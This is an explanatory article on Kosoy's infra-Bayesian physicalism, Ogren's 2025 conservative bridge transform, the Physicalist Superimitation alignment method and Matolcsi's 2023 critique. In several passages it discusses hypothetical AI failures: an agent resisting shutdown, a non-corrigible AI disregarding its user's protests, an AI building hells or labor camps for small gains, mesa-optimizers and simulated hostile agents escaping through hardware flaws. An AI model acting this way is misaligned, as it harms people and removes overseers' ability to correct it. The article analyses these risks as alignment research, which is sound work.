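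The principle makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, though many people can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, and Kosoy and Diffractor recognized that this gives it a reason to resist shutdown. An extra copy of the agent can never make it worse off, and if several copies have different experiences, Kosoy and Diffractor's definition counts only the best-off one.

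In 2021 Kosoy and Diffractor offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so the theory may need an account of Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
- The formalism may be wrong. They mentioned a cheap repair, which was to keep only the parts of the bridge transform with the largest records, but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.
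- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering might reflect some belief in an afterlife.
- People might have to accept the principle, strange as it is.

They also argued that the practical harm might be small. An AI that followed a user's values under this constraint would go wrong if it had to choose between destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only if a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no reason to. The one exception they found was an AI serving several users, which might give each of them a separate world, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob. About a year later, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something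 philosophically strange.

One reader defended the principle on evolutionary grounds, arguing that ancestors who strongly avoided certain kinds of suffering left more descendants. On this view, a wish not to exist might be a by-product of that aversion, and one that people would give up on reflection. This might explain where the wish comes from, but it gives an AI no reason to ignore the wish in people who still have it.

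### The torture example

In 2023, Matolcsi used the principle to make a sharper objection. If a physicalist agent could get an ice cream by creating a hell and tormenting people there for eons, it would do so, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment can't have negative value. In a less fanciful version, an AI forces the population of Earth into labor camps because this slightly speeds up the launch of its space probes, which then reach a larger part of the universe and fill it with happy computations.

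According to Matolcsi, Kosoy's best answer was that the universe is probably finite. The space and energy used for a hell could have supported a heaven, so the agent has a reason not to build the hell. Matolcsi doubted that this would be enough, because an agent that had already simulated most ordinary pleasures might look for new ones, such as the joy of rescuing somebody from a torture chamber or a sadist's enjoyment of torture.

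The opportunity-cost argument does not answer Matolcsi's main objection, because it treats suffering as wasteful but not as bad in itself. Suppose a region could support either lives worth 100 or a labor camp that is worth nothing in itself but brings forward gains of 101 elsewhere. The agent would build the camp, however much people suffered in it. Kosoy told Matolcsi that the argument might easily be wrong, and that working out the mathematics was a better way to understand the problem than philosophical debate.

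Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesian physicalism was basically "a failed framework". He found its questions among the most interesting in Kosoy's agenda, but saw no way to remove the monotonicity principle without changing the whole theory. He wrote that he would rather face an AI that killed everybody to make paperclips than one that could not regard anything as worse than non-existence. The principle also put him off examining Physicalist Superimitation, the alignment method Kosoy had built on the theory.

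### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle. Ogren is married to Kosoy and credits her with the mathematics, so the repair came from within the program. He calls the 2021 construction the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform.

The conservative transform starts from the liberal one and keeps only its maximal members, the contributions that cannot move weight to larger records and still pass the tests. These describe a universe that runs as little computation as the original belief permits. The transform then applies the same changes of output as before to these members and adds the results to the set. This prevents a belief from specifying the answer to a computation that the universe has not run. Finally, the transform adds all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions,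 so the result is again a proper infra-Bayesian belief.

In the three small cases, the two transforms give the following probabilities that the program runs.

| Arrangement | Liberal transform (2021) | Conservative transform (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows the output | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp depends partly on the output | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Stone does not depend on the output | 0 to 1 | 0 |

An agent that uses the conservative transform can be certain that a program isn't running, which gives it a reason to prevent torture. In the earlier example, its worst-case loss is now 0.1 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, so it pays. Ogren's version also lets a selfish agent with several copies care about all of them, whereas the 2021 definition considered only the best-off one.

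Ogren proved that the new transform always produces what he calls a computationalist hypothesis, a belief about outputs and records that meets two conditions. The true list of answers must be in the record, and the belief must treat every answer that the record leaves open as possibly correct. He also proved that applying the transform again, with the records in place of physical states, returns the same belief. The transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those according to which particular programs do not run. Intersections and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist, which he considers weak evidence that the concept is natural.

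The repair is essentially one that Kosoy and Diffractor considered in 2021, with an extra step to keep the result consistent. They had set it aside because it breaks two properties of the liberal transform. One is that when an agent's belief becomes more precise, its conclusions about which programs are running should narrow and never reverse. Ogren confirms that the conservative transform lacks this property, and his counterexample is in effect the stone example. An agent that knows nothing about the program's output is certain that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 0, the record {0, 1} fails the test, and the agent concludes that the program must be running.

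This reversal makes some sense if the agent found the answer by running the program, since the universe then did run it, but less if the agent inferred the answer from a general theorem. An agent that considers the program harmful would also have a reason not to learn its output. Ogren presents a related tendency as an advantage, since such an agent would rely on rough estimates to avoid simulating somebody's suffering in detail. Alignment researchers call the harm an AI does to people it simulates while reasoning "mindcrime". Ogren concedes that avoiding it may interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to tolerate some risk, for instance by ignoring mindcrime on one trusted computer.

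The other property concerns more detailed descriptions of the world, which can reverse the agent's conclusions under the conservative transform. Suppose a coarse description mentions only a closed machine, which looks the same whatever its program outputs, and a finer description includes a screen inside it. The conservative transform makes the agent certain that the program isn't running under the coarse description, and certain that it is under the finer one. The liberal transform would have left the question open until the agent knew about the screen. The agent's values are still defined over the same things after such a change of model, but its earlier confidence that nobody was suffering inside the machine may have been wrong. The conservative transform can therefore represent torture as bad only by giving up the caution about hidden computations that had motivated the 2021 design.

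Ogren answers Matolcsi's complaint that the theory could not represent anything as worse than nothing. He does this by changing one construction, where Matolcsi had expected to have to replace the whole machinery. Ogren's theorems do not show whether the new agents can learn, or whether the repair harms learning in some way, as Kosoy and Diffractor had predicted. He names the missing connection to learning theory as the largest gap in physicalism. Closing it would require defining regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, and then proving bounds on it. He would also like a list of requirements that only one bridge transform can satisfy, which would show whether the conservative version is the right one or merely an improvement.

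The earlier application to quantum mechanics also needs rechecking, because several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that the 2021 theory does not exactly reproduce the probabilities of the standard Copenhagen interpretation. It does prove a weaker statistical agreement, in which observations that are very unlikely under one are also unlikely to have to occur under the other.

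## Physicalist Superimitation, 2022–2023

In 2022 Kosoy designed an alignment method based on the physicalist theory. An AI that follows it works out who its user is, infers what that person values, and acts on those values. She first called the method PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then restated it as Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in 2023. A superimitator learns how another agent behaves and then pursues the same goals much more effectively than that agent can. Most research on inferring goals from behavior aims only to match the original agent, or to do what it does with fewer random mistakes.

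Kosoy described the method as informal. She thought the case for a mathematical theory of agents was much stronger than the case for this use of it.

### Finding the agents

The AI holds many hypotheses about the universe and goes through the same steps in each. It first has to know which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, had supplied a tool for this, the bridge transform. Most running programs are not agents, however, so the AI also needs a measure of how well a program pursues a goal. Their measure is

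*g*(*G* | ξ; ζ, *L*) = −log₂ Pr[*L*(π; *G*, ζ) ≤ *L*(π₀; *G*, ζ)]

Here *G* is the program, π₀ is the policy it actually follows, and π is a random policy drawn from a baseline distribution ξ. The loss function *L* measures how bad each outcome is, and *L*(π; *G*, ζ) is the expected loss if *G* followed π, given prior beliefs ζ. The value of *g* therefore depends on how often a random policy would do at least as well as π₀. If one random policy in 1,024 would, *g* is 10, and each additional point halves that proportion.

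The measure needs a loss function, and anything looks competent under the right one. A table, for example, scores well if the goal is for it to stay exactly where it is. Kosoy therefore penalizes complicated goals. Let *U* be a utility function (a loss function with the sign reversed), and let *K*(*U*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program counts as an agent if some *U* makes *g* − *K*(*U*) large, which requires a goal that is short to state and hard to achieve by chance.

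This way of finding agents is meant to avoid two difficulties in describing people as agents. Watching a person does not reveal what they would have done in other circumstances, and it is unclear whether their inputs and outputs are at the retina and muscles, at the surface of the brain, or further in. In the physicalist theory, an agent is a program, which already specifies its responses to situations that never arise. Kosoy speculates that a mature version would treat some of a person's inner life as an exchange with an internal computer, so that "behavior" would include conscious thought. She does not know how this would work in practice for humans.

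### Picking out the user

An AI that can identify agents must still determine which one to serve. A physicalist hypothesis covers events before the AI existed, so the AI can look for agents that existed before it did. In the 2022 version, an agent *H* is a precursor of the AI if *H* could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. Precursors therefore include both the engineer who switches the AI on and a cat that could have bitten through the power cable.

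The definition fails if a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer switches the AI on, because supposing that she doesn't would contradict the hypothesis and leave nothing to evaluate. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are not much more complicated to describe, in the hope that one of them leaves the engineer's choice open.

The AI next classifies its precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should be classed as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant. Malign precursors are the hostile simulators in Christiano's argument, and the AI rejects any hypothesis that contains one. The classifier could use each agent's *g*, the computing power it seems to have, and a rough model of humans taken from neuroscience. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building this classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science.

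To single out one person, she proposed measuring influence, which is how much one agent's later observations would reveal about another agent's action if that action were random. The user sees nearly everything the AI displays, and the AI sees much of what the user does, so each quickly influences the other. The 2023 version relies mainly on this. The AI is switched on in a room with one person, and nobody else in the universe influences it, and is influenced by it, as quickly and strongly during its first moments. The designers would have to make sure that no other agent is in the room and set the threshold for agency high enough to exclude insects.

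### Inferring what the user wants

Once the AI has found the user's program, it gives each candidate utility function a probability:

*P*(*U*) ∝ 2^(*g* − *K*(*U*))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and *g* is the user's score when *U* is the goal. A goal becomes twice as probable if its description is one bit shorter, or if random policies would match the user's success half as often.

Suppose that Alice picks a fruit ten times, each time from four fruits of which one is red, and that she picks the red one nine times. A policy that picks uniformly at random makes all 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences equally likely. The first candidate, *U*₁, counts red fruits, and we can suppose it takes 8 bits to write down. The second, *U*₂, equals 1 for the exact sequence that Alice picked and 0 for any other. Recording ten choices among four fruits takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take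 5 more.

| Goal | Random sequences that do at least as well | *g* | *K* | *g* − *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U*₁: red fruits | 31 | 15.05 | 8 | 7.05 |
| *U*₂: this exact sequence | 1 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

One sequence has ten red fruits and thirty have nine, which makes 31. The scores differ by 12.05, so the formula favors "Alice likes red fruit" by about 4,200 to 1, even though Alice made a mistake and *U*₂ fits her perfectly. If she had taken only five red fruits, the odds would be about 1.6 to 1, and the AI would have little idea what she wanted.

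The AI infers what the user wants only from the user as she was before it began to influence her. If it served her later wishes instead, it would have an incentive to change them to make its job easier. Many programs would fit the same past, so the AI would have to choose among them, probably by preferring short ones.

### Acting on the result

In the simplest version, the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all its hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each hypothesis. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one. Utility functions have no common scale, so the 2022 text proposed either normalizing them or choosing the policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by prior probability.

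In 2023 Kosoy suggested adding a bargaining stage. The AI would also infer each possible user's beliefs, then start from the policy it had already chosen and look for another that was better for all of them. It would use Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. A possible user could then accept less influence in worlds she thinks unlikely in return for more in worlds she thinks likely.

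All of this specifies what the AI should optimize, but not how a real machine would do it. Kosoy hopes for an efficient algorithm that comes close to the optimum, as some learning algorithms approach the best Bayesian policy without tracking every hypothesis.

Kosoy favors this method over competitors such as debate and quantilization partly because of performance. In debate, AI systems argue for rival answers before a human judge, which limits them to what the judge can follow. Quantilization makes an AI choose at random from the best few percent of its plans, which limits how hard it can optimize. Quantilized debate combines the two and would have both limits. A superimitator works directly towards goals in the world, with no restriction on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its effects. Kosoy also believes that only her method has a plausible account of why no hostile agent would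 arise inside the system. She expects the underlying theory to be useful for analyzing debate and quantilization too, and allows that her own method may sacrifice some performance.

### Why Kosoy expects the AI to be aligned

Kosoy proposes to call an AI aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. A rational user would ask for this when deciding which AI to switch on. A superhuman AI can start from the user's beliefs and still do better than the user, because it sees more evidence and can compute more.

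Alignment therefore requires more than shared values, because an AI with the right values could still become convinced of something that the user would never have believed. To address this, Kosoy relies on her conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe come to agree if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

The hard case is a hostile simulation, in which somebody has a reason to simulate everything that Alice sees. A Cartesian Alice may conclude that she is in the simulation, while Bob, who is less important, sees no reason to think that he is. But if Alice watches Bob closely, the simulators have to simulate him too. A physicalist Bob regards that simulation as himself, so he takes the possibility that he is simulated as seriously as Alice does. The same would hold if Alice were the AI and Bob were the user.

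The simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, one that fools the AI but that the user would not recognize as herself. Kosoy answers that the copy has to withstand the AI's scrutiny, and that the agent detector could be made to accept crude copies. The user's prior may also differ from the AI's. That hardly matters while both can learn, but traps can make an early difference permanent.

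The conjecture covers only physicalist agents, and people may not be that kind of agent. When Kosoy wrote the 2023 version, the monotonicity principle prevented a physicalist agent from wanting a computation not to run, but people plainly do sometimes want this. One workaround was a "transcartesian" design for the AI, in which hypotheses describe the world from the user's point of view. This design needs its own bridge rule. Such an AI might wrongly accept a simulation hypothesis, but Kosoy argued that it would do so only if the user would find the hypothesis equally convincing.

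### What is missing

| Part of the method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs run | A definition | A practical way to compute it |
| Which programs are agents | Several tentative definitions | A version that accounts for limited computing power |
| What an agent values | A best-guess formula | A theorem that capable agents have nearly unambiguous values |
| Who the user is | Informal procedures | A classifier, and a proof that the AI finds the right person |
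| Whether the AI's beliefs suit the user | A conjecture | A precise statement and a proof |
| How the AI outperforms the user | Proposed mechanisms | A theorem that the user ends up better off |

The third row is the weakest point. Kosoy said in 2022 that she had thought about the formula only briefly and was far from confident in it, though she was optimistic that some similar formula was right. In 2023 she considered the most favorable case, in which the user is a perfect AIXI agent with a known prior, and conjectured that any two computable utility functions that lead to the same AIXI policy are equivalent, apart from minor differences. She later marked the conjecture as false but allowed that another version might be true.

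Kosoy points out a dilemma that would remain even with a correct theorem of this sort. The AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only if the user already pursues it perfectly, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. If the user is imperfect, the AI could do better, but errors in the inference might cancel out the gains. Kosoy wants to give the AI an advantage that does not depend on the quality of the inference, such as more sensors or, preferably, faster computers, but nobody has proved that this advantage would outweigh the errors.

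Traps are another gap, since a physicalist AI cannot safely learn about them by trial and error either. In her notes on the physicalist theory, Kosoy proposes letting the AI learn only about mathematics at first. During training, one part of the system, with no view of the outside world, would run computations on an isolated computer and then write a program for the part that acts. Running most computations does no lasting harm, so the AI could experiment there with little risk. This would help it approximate the best plan according to its prior, but it would not learn whether the prior was right about the world's traps. Kosoy also deliberately ignores any side effects of the computations themselves.

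In August 2022 a team in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, proposed testing part of the method. *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* describes a plan to construct model agents, check whether the definition of *g* and the formula for utilities give sensible answers about them, and eventually build a working system for learning goals from behavior. The first commenter could not tell what the team meant to test, but thought it sounded like a great project. Kosoy said that a real-world demonstration would take many people many years. She recommended starting with proofs about Cartesian agents and, because of the risks, advised against practical implementations until the theory was further along. The team replied that it had only toy settings in mind. The proposal contains no results, and it is unclear whether anyone carried out the test. In 2023 Kosoy's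 account of the agency measure still consisted of definitions, a few simple properties and open problems.

The changes Kosoy has recorded since then concern the foundations more than the steps of the method. At the end of 2024 she reported a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, which Ogren published in 2025. She also renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism and the method Computational Superimitation, or COSI.

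### Whether people have a utility function to infer

Many readers have objected that no utility function describes people, because people contradict themselves, change their minds and give in to habits. Kosoy gives two answers. The first is that people recognize much of their irrationality as irrational and change their behavior when they learn of it. She takes this as a sign that the irrationality comes from limited time or information, or from noise, rather than from what they want.

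Her second answer is that the objection undermines itself. Anyone who asks whether an AI is safe, or which AI to build, already assumes that people have values and can make choices based on them. This idea may be only an approximation, but so is the sun's center of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to consist of several agents, or to want different things at different times, she would extend the theory, though she suspects that such agents might cooperate well enough to count as one.

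The second answer shows that alignment presupposes values of some kind, but it gives no reason to think that this formula would find them. The fruit example shows how the formula could go wrong. Suppose that on every tenth pick Alice habitually takes the nearest fruit, which is never the red one on those picks. Let *U*₃ reward red fruit on the first nine picks of every ten and the nearest fruit on the tenth, and let it take 18 bits to specify. After ten picks, *U*₃ scores 20 − 18 = 2, still below *U*₁. After a hundred picks, *U*₃ has a *g* of 200, while *U*₁ has only about 140 because ten of the picks count as mistakes under it. The formula now favors *U*₃ by about 2^50 to 1, and the AI concludes that Alice's habit is one of her values.

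Kosoy's first answer suggests a solution, because the AI is supposed to evaluate Alice's whole program, including what she would do if somebody pointed out the habit. If she would then drop it, *U*₃ no longer fits. But this works only for faults that people would correct. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises the harder case of biases so widespread and systematic that even a very good theory might be unable to distinguish them from values people really share.

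Someone who read a summary of the method found a more extreme version. A utility function that rewards behaving exactly as Alice's brain would has a fixed length, but its *g* keeps rising as she makes more choices. If a full description of how Alice chooses took 1,000 bits, this function would overtake *U*₁ after about 1,600 picks. An AI that adopted it would have no goal except that Alice keep doing whatever she does.

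Some variants of the agency measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* guard against this by drawing the random policy from a distribution that favors short programs. A random policy then has at least roughly a 2^−1000 chance of copying Alice, no matter how long she goes on, so the copying function gains at most about 1,000 bits, roughly the amount deducted for its complexity. The change also makes the measure stricter about everything else. Always taking the red fruit needs only a short program, so Alice gets almost no credit for it. Even a chess champion would get little, because a short program that searched every possible game would play better, and the measure ignores how long the search would take. Kosoy acknowledges that the measure inherits AIXI's problems and will eventually need a notion of complexity that accounts for computing resources.

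### An AI that does not defer

Many alignment researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down even if it disagrees. A superimitator is not corrigible, because once it is confident about who its user is and what she values, it defers to her only as far as those values require. Kosoy listed this as a weakness in 2022. If the inference is wrong, the user's protests may not help, because the AI acts on the values it believes she had before it was switched on.

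Matolcsi worries that a powerful AI would impose computationalism on people. An assistant that accepted correction could give up the philosophy when people objected, whereas a superimitator has it built into the way it represents values. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* makes a similar point about the method as a whole. It argues that although the AI would respect the user's wish, which the user presumably has, to leave some decisions to future generations, relying on one formal theory of what a preference is would still have a lasting effect on the future. It also expresses doubt that anyone understands computation well enough to commit to such a theory.

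Kosoy thinks that corrigibility is not a natural concept, so it is hard to define and therefore hard to build, and she is relatively pessimistic about methods that depend on it. She thinks weaker safeguards may be possible, such as a "Hippocratic" condition that keeps the AI from doing catastrophic harm out of ignorance, and that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would also help. In a later discussion, a commenter hoped that she and Diffractor would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence based on COSI. Speaking for herself and for CORAL, her research organization, Kosoy replied that she hopes for a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have been extensively checked.

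Kosoy's argument against corrigibility would be stronger if her alternative were easier to define. Both approaches are unfinished, and an error in a corrigible system leaves people a chance to fix it. Her plan requires the theory to be right before anyone switches the AI on, which is why she insists on proofs.

### Mistaking somebody else for the user

The AI might also serve the wrong agent, partly because of how the bridge transform determines which programs are running. Suppose a computer tests whether a large number is prime and displays the answer. A second program, which nobody runs, would test whether the number is composite and always give the opposite answer. If the second program's answer were different, the display would be different too, so the transform counts that program as running. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* gives a similar example with two programs, one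 that searches for a proof that a formal system is consistent and one that searches for a proof that it is inconsistent. It concludes that the method finds the computations whose results the universe contains information about, which is a larger class than the computations the universe runs.

According to the critique, Kosoy had acknowledged this problem in conversation, and it is too deeply rooted in the theory to fix quickly. How much it harms the search for the user is uncertain. A program that merely mirrors the user would probably have much the same values, but an agent that exists only as an implication of other computations is not one the AI should serve.

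Sorting the precursors is a more practical difficulty. According to the critique, a model of human cognition would probably help little, because the AI will consider an enormous range of hypothetical simulators, some of whom resemble humans as closely as the details of its search allow. A crude model of a person would let some of them through, and nobody has a precise one. Kosoy's 2023 version depends less on the classifier, since it identifies the user by their close contact with the AI at the start. But Kosoy had conceded earlier that a cleverly arranged simulation might put a hostile agent in that position, so this test cannot replace the others unless the conjecture about shared beliefs holds.

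### Agents inside the system

Training can produce a system that contains an agent with goals of its own, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Kosoy argues that in her design such an agent could arise only within a hypothesis. The AI learns hypotheses about the world and then calculates the best policy from them, and she suspects that the calculation cannot create a new agent because it involves no learning. A plausible hypothesis in which a hostile agent controls what the AI sees is a hostile simulation. In 2022 Kosoy relied on the classifier to reject such hypotheses. She later hoped that the conjecture about shared beliefs would make this unnecessary, because the AI would then accept only hypotheses that the user could accept too.

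A reader asked whether an agent could instead hide in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. A real AI cannot check every hypothesis and would have to use shortcuts, and an agent inside a shortcut could steer the search towards a subtly wrong picture of the user. Kosoy answered that the AI's learning algorithm would come with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the right hypothesis with high probability, so the AI would not run on improvised shortcuts. The reader accepted this and said he had overlooked the role of mathematical guarantees in the method.

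The answer depends on an algorithm that does not exist yet. In a footnote to her argument, Kosoy also observed that modern deep reinforcement learning does not clearly separate learning a model from calculating a policy. She proposed treating whatever such a system learns about the value of its actions as part of the hypothesis, so the AI would have to screen that for hostile agents too.

A simulated hostile agent could also escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer, and the AI might run such a simulation if it assumes that programs never have side effects. Kosoy would give the AI prior beliefs about this danger, for instance that the great majority of programs do not attack the machine they run on. She hopes that some range of priors would protect the AI while still letting it run programs, and such a range should be easier to find the more secure the hardware is.

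## The 2023 critical review and the dispute over relevance to real AI

Physicalist Superimitation relies on theorems and algorithms that do not exist yet. In 2023 David Matolcsi published a critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He found that the theory had solved few of its original problems, doubted that even a finished version would help with the AI systems people are likely to build, and advised new researchers to start elsewhere.

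Matolcsi came from pure mathematics and wrote the review near the end of a three-and-a-half-month SERI MATS fellowship in which Kosoy mentored him. He spent about three months on the theory and said he had not come close to understanding it in full detail. By Kosoy's estimate, only three people fully understood the founding articles. Matolcsi knew performance guarantees best, the subject of his companion article *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, so his judgments on them carry more weight than those on physicalism, parts of which he said still confused him. He also stressed that he was not criticizing Kosoy, who had picked questions she found important and made some progress on them.

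### What the theory had solved by 2023

Matolcsi took AIXI as his starting point and went through its weaknesses one at a time.

| Weakness of AIXI | Matolcsi's verdict on infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| The true environment is not among its hypotheses | An improvement, but of unclear size |
| It has no good account of games against similar agents | Only very preliminary results |
| It does badly when something predicts its choices | Handled well |
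| It cannot learn safely about traps | Not addressed |
| It learns extremely slowly, from an uncomputable prior | Not addressed |
| Its idea of a simple hypothesis depends on its own viewpoint | A promising attempt, without proofs |
| Hostile simulators could mislead it | Resists the known argument, perhaps not others |
| Its values may lose their meaning when its world model changes | Solved, if everything valuable is a computation |

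He considered traps the most serious weakness. With one prior, AIXI might repeat a single safe action forever, and with another it might soon kill itself by experimenting. Suppose action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while action 1 either gives 1 at every step or kills the agent, which then gets nothing. An agent that gives death a probability of 0.6 expects 0.4 per step from action 1, so it takes action 0. That action has the same result under both hypotheses, so the agent never learns which is true and keeps taking action 0. An agent that gives death a probability of 0.1 expects 0.9 per step from action 1 and tries it immediately.

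An infra-Bayesian agent with the same weights on the two hypotheses behaves the same way. If it instead has Knightian uncertainty between them, it never takes action 1, because the worst case is death. Kosoy had some ideas about traps, but Matolcsi thought the problem would need a completely separate theory.

Slow learning is less of a failure, because Kosoy was not trying to solve it at this stage. An agent that can cope with many kinds of environment needs many hypotheses, and so takes longer to find the right one. Matolcsi thought progress on non-realizability might make it easier to design a reasonable prior, but he did not consider this obvious.

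Matolcsi's doubts about the theory's answer to non-realizability concern how much an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave out. A credal set does not have to describe the whole world, but a vague one may guarantee very little reward. For example, a delivery robot's hypothesis might describe every street exactly but place no limits on what other drivers do. The set then includes the case in which drivers block every road the robot chooses, so no policy guarantees any deliveries. The hypothesis becomes useful only when it limits the drivers, for instance by capping the share of roads they can block. Matolcsi suspected that an agent in the real world would need hypotheses so detailed that they would be infeasible too. Nobody had shown how much detail is enough, so this remained a suspicion, but it explains why he could call the theory an improvement without saying how large.

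He was more enthusiastic about how infra-Bayesianism handles problems with predictors. He considered its failure in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes minor, because adding a little randomness fixes it. But he was not convinced that such problems matter much for alignment.

Physicalism interested him most. He took it as a good sign that a theory built to explain simplicity also offered an answer to how an agent's values can survive a change in its picture of the world. But the monotonicity principle led him to call physicalism a failed framework, and he also criticized the difficulty of the formalism. Its standard objects include probability distributions over convex sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations, and he found it a huge struggle to calculate even the simplest toy example.

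He also saw no strong reason why a theory of simplicity should need infra-Bayesianism, and suspected that Kosoy had used it because she was already thinking in those terms. Kosoy's partial answer is that the bridge transform breaks down if single probability distributions replace its credal sets. This explains why her construction needs imprecise beliefs, but another construction might not need them.

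One problem with simplicity remains in both theories. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could devise a language in which Bertrand Russell's teapot, an undetectable teapot orbiting the sun, takes only a few bits to describe. An agent that measured simplicity in this language would consider the teapot probable, and no observation would correct it. Matolcsi suspected that there is no objective solution and that false beliefs about things nobody will ever observe may not matter much.

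Matolcsi's overall complaint was that the work consisted mostly of definitions, theory-building and conjectures. He wanted to see desirable properties that researchers could prove for infra-Bayesian agents but that were false or unprovable for AIXI, and he found very few. The founders' 2020 theorem about patient agents applied only to learnable hypotheses, and they had said little about which hypotheses are learnable. He was not surprised by the shortage, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years, and he found their output impressive given those conditions. He objected that newcomers who read the problems at the start of the articles and then a long series of formulas get the impression that the formulas must solve most of the problems.

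### Advice to newcomers

Matolcsi advised new researchers to read about the open problems of embedded agency, choose one, and try to build their own framework before studying Kosoy's. He wrote that they would probably fail, but would then better understand what infra-Bayesianism is for, and had some chance of finding an approach that made progress easier. He regretted not spending at least a few weeks on this himself. He thought people interested in non-realizability could turn to infra-Bayesianism sooner, because it might offer real insights there. For the questions behind physicalism, he recommended hardly looking at the existing theory at first, to avoid inheriting its assumptions.

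His reason was that there was not yet much evidence for the theory. Choosing it therefore meant trusting Kosoy's hunch over one's own, and he believed that Kosoy also thought the evidence was not yet strong. The framework's history partly supports this advice, because Diffractor and Kosoy themselves came to sets of distributions independently. But economists had already been working with such sets for decades, and a newcomer who works alone may spend months rediscovering published results.

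He also warned about researchers' motives. He had applied to work with Kosoy because her agenda seemed closest to his training, and he had met other mathematicians who chose it for the same reason. He compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails. He exempted Kosoy, who he believed would switch to programming or philosophy if she thought either more useful.

For those who still wanted to study infra-Bayesianism, he recommended waiting for a more readable textbook, which Kosoy had told him somebody was writing. He also hoped that someone would write a follow-up in a year or two, and set three questions for it:

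1. Are there more results that feel like satisfactory answers to the problems of embedded agency?
2. Do researchers better understand what performance an agent can guarantee in general environments?
3. Is there an alternative to physicalism without the monotonicity principle, or a very strong argument that the principle is harmless?

Ogren answered the third in 2025 with the conservative bridge transform, but did not settle whether the new agents can learn. New theorems address the second, including those in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose first author is Diffractor.

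### The Napoleon argument

Matolcsi also doubted that we can learn anything useful about real agents from a theory of ideal ones, and even good answers to all three questions would not remove that doubt. He agreed in principle that one can model a capable agent as an approximation of an ideal one, but he doubted that the approximation would be close enough by the time AI becomes dangerous. His argument has roughly four steps.

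1. The first AI systems able to defeat humanity, or to protect it, will be about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller combined, with an immense ability to copy themselves.
2. Minds at that level are collections of heuristics, and they resemble an ideal agent only weakly. Napoleon had goals that he pursued fairly consistently, and he sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence.
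3. With so weak a resemblance, the mathematics of the ideal adds nothing useful to the rough idea that the agent has goals and beliefs and usually acts on them. Knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals to predict Napoleon's movements, or his schoolteacher to raise him as a peaceful citizen.
4. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore unlikely to help anyone align the first dangerous AI.

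Matolcsi himself supplied the best test of the third step when he explained why someone might study ideal agents. The ideal chess player uses minimax, a procedure that works backwards from every possible end of the game and assumes that each side chooses its best move. No computer can carry it out for the whole of chess, but it is simple enough to reason about. Scholar's mate is an opening trap that checkmates a careless opponent on the fourth move. Black has a defense, so one can prove that a minimax player never falls for it. Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero both approximate minimax, so one can expect that they won't fall for it either, a conclusion that would be hard to reach by examining Kasparov's neurons.

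The example shows that we can use ideal play to predict a real player who falls far short of it. Kasparov does not play perfect chess, but he does not make mistakes as large as falling for scholar's mate. The same prediction would fail for a beginner. Even for Kasparov, we can predict only what he will avoid, not which of several sound defenses he will choose. A theory of ideal agents might similarly identify mistakes that a sufficiently capable AI would not make, even if the AI were a tangle of heuristics. The third step therefore does not follow from the second.

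Matolcsi could reply that we can predict Kasparov will avoid scholar's mate without minimax, just by knowing that Kasparov wants to win and is very good at chess. Matolcsi's third step allows this kind of rough knowledge, so the chess example does not refute his argument. Refuting it would require a surprising prediction that still holds for imperfect agents.

Bell and colleagues' theorem about learners that end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem comes close, since few people would guess the result just from knowing that such a learner seeks reward. But it describes a type of algorithm people actually use, and Matolcsi favors that sort of mathematics. In 2023 infra-Bayesianism had no comparable prediction about existing AI systems.

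The Napoleon argument is also about understanding an AI that somebody else has trained by opaque methods. Kosoy wants to use the theory to design an AI, and an engineer can make a machine resemble its ideal more closely than evolution made Napoleon resemble his. Matolcsi considered this possibility and could imagine researchers replacing deep learning, but he would be "profoundly surprised" if the replacement were easy to understand. He expected opaque training to produce a transformative AI before anyone had a method they understood.

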